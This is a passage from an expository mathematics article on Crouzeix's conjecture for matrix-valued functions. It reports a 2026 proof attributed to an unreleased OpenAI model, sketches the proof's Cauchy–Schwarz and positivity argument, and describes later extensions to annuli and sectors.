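The argument stops in dimension 4, where there is room for two orthogonal planes. Åhag and colleagues show that the reduction still narrows the search, because a 4 × 4 counterexample would have to appear for a 2 × 2 function F.

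Åhag and colleagues also found a limit to the abstract approach. Clouâtre, Ostermann and Ransford had stated a complete version of their conjecture for arbitrary operator algebras, including noncommutative ones. Åhag and colleagues disproved it with a three-dimensional algebra and a homomorphism of norm at least 2.002 from it into the 2 × 2 matrices. This does not affect Crouzeix's conjecture, because functions of a single matrix always commute.

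### All sizes

OpenAI has now proved the complete version for matrices of every size, in two manuscripts that Looi dates to 23 and 26 September 2026 and that were released in October. An unreleased internal model produced the manuscripts in that release, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on Lance Fortnow's website. *What the Machine Invented* records that the theorem also holds for bounded operators on any Hilbert space, and that the release includes a Lean formalisation of this more general result.

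One manuscript constructs a matrix S as in Paulsen's theorem. If f maps a suitable region around W(A) conformally onto the unit disk, then S can be chosen so that ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖ ≤ 2 and ‖Sf(A)S⁻¹‖ ≤ 1. The other manuscript proves the inequality directly and shows how to avoid using commutation. Its argument takes a few lines when W(A) lies in the open unit disk.

Let ‖F‖ ≤ 1 on the disk, let κ = ‖F(A)‖ > 0, and choose unit vectors x and y with F(A)x = κy and F(A)∗y = κx. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the d pieces of x, and let Y be the matrix formed the same way from y. Let p² be the sum of the squared moduli of all entries of the matrices X∗AᵏX over all k ≥ 0, and define q² and c² in the same way from Y∗AᵏY and Y∗AᵏX.

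For every matrix polynomial G,

y∗F(A)G(A)x = κ · x∗G(A)x and y∗G(A)F(A)x = κ · y∗G(A)y.

Here F multiplies G on the left in one product and on the right in the other, so nothing has to commute. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, c is the least upper bound of |y∗G(A)x| over all G whose mean square on the unit circle is 1, and p and q are the corresponding bounds for the other two expressions. Multiplying G by F on either side does not increase its mean square, so κp ≤ c and κq ≤ c.

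The positive density gives an inequality in the other direction. For |t| = 1, the matrix N(t) = (I − t̄A)⁻¹ + ((I − t̄A)⁻¹)∗ is 2π times the density, so it is positive semidefinite. It follows that

2‖Y∗NX‖₂² ≤ ‖X∗NX‖₂² + ‖Y∗NY‖₂²,

where ‖·‖₂² is the sum of the squared moduli of the entries. Average both sides over the circle. Different powers of t do not interact, so the left side is at least 2c² and the right side at most 4p² + 4q². Combining this with the bounds on p and q gives 2c² ≤ 8c²/κ². Taking G = F shows that c is not zero, so κ ≤ 2.

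For other convex regions, the proof replaces the powers of z with the region's Faber polynomials, which come from the conformal map of its exterior. Faber polynomials are not orthogonal on the boundary, so the proof instead gets the mean-square estimate from the positivity of the double-layer density for single points.

In November 2026, Putinar and Tsikalas turned this argument into a general method. They measure G in a Hilbert space of holomorphic functions chosen to suit the problem. If the space satisfies a positivity condition at A, the constant is √2 · M, where M is the largest factor by which multiplying by a function F with ‖F‖ ≤ 1 can increase the norm in that space.

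For the annulus, the squared norm of a Laurent series with coefficients cₙ is Σ R^(2|n|) |cₙ|². The sum of the mean squares on the two boundary circles has the same form, but with weight R^(2n) + R^(−2n), which is between one and two times R^(2|n|). Multiplication by F does not increase this boundary sum, so M ≤ √2 and the constant is 2. Jin's bound for the annulus therefore also holds for matrix-valued functions.

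If W(A) lies in a sector with a right angle at its corner, the same method gives the constant √2 for that sector, again for functions F of every size. This constant is the best possible, and the result answers a question of Crouzeix.
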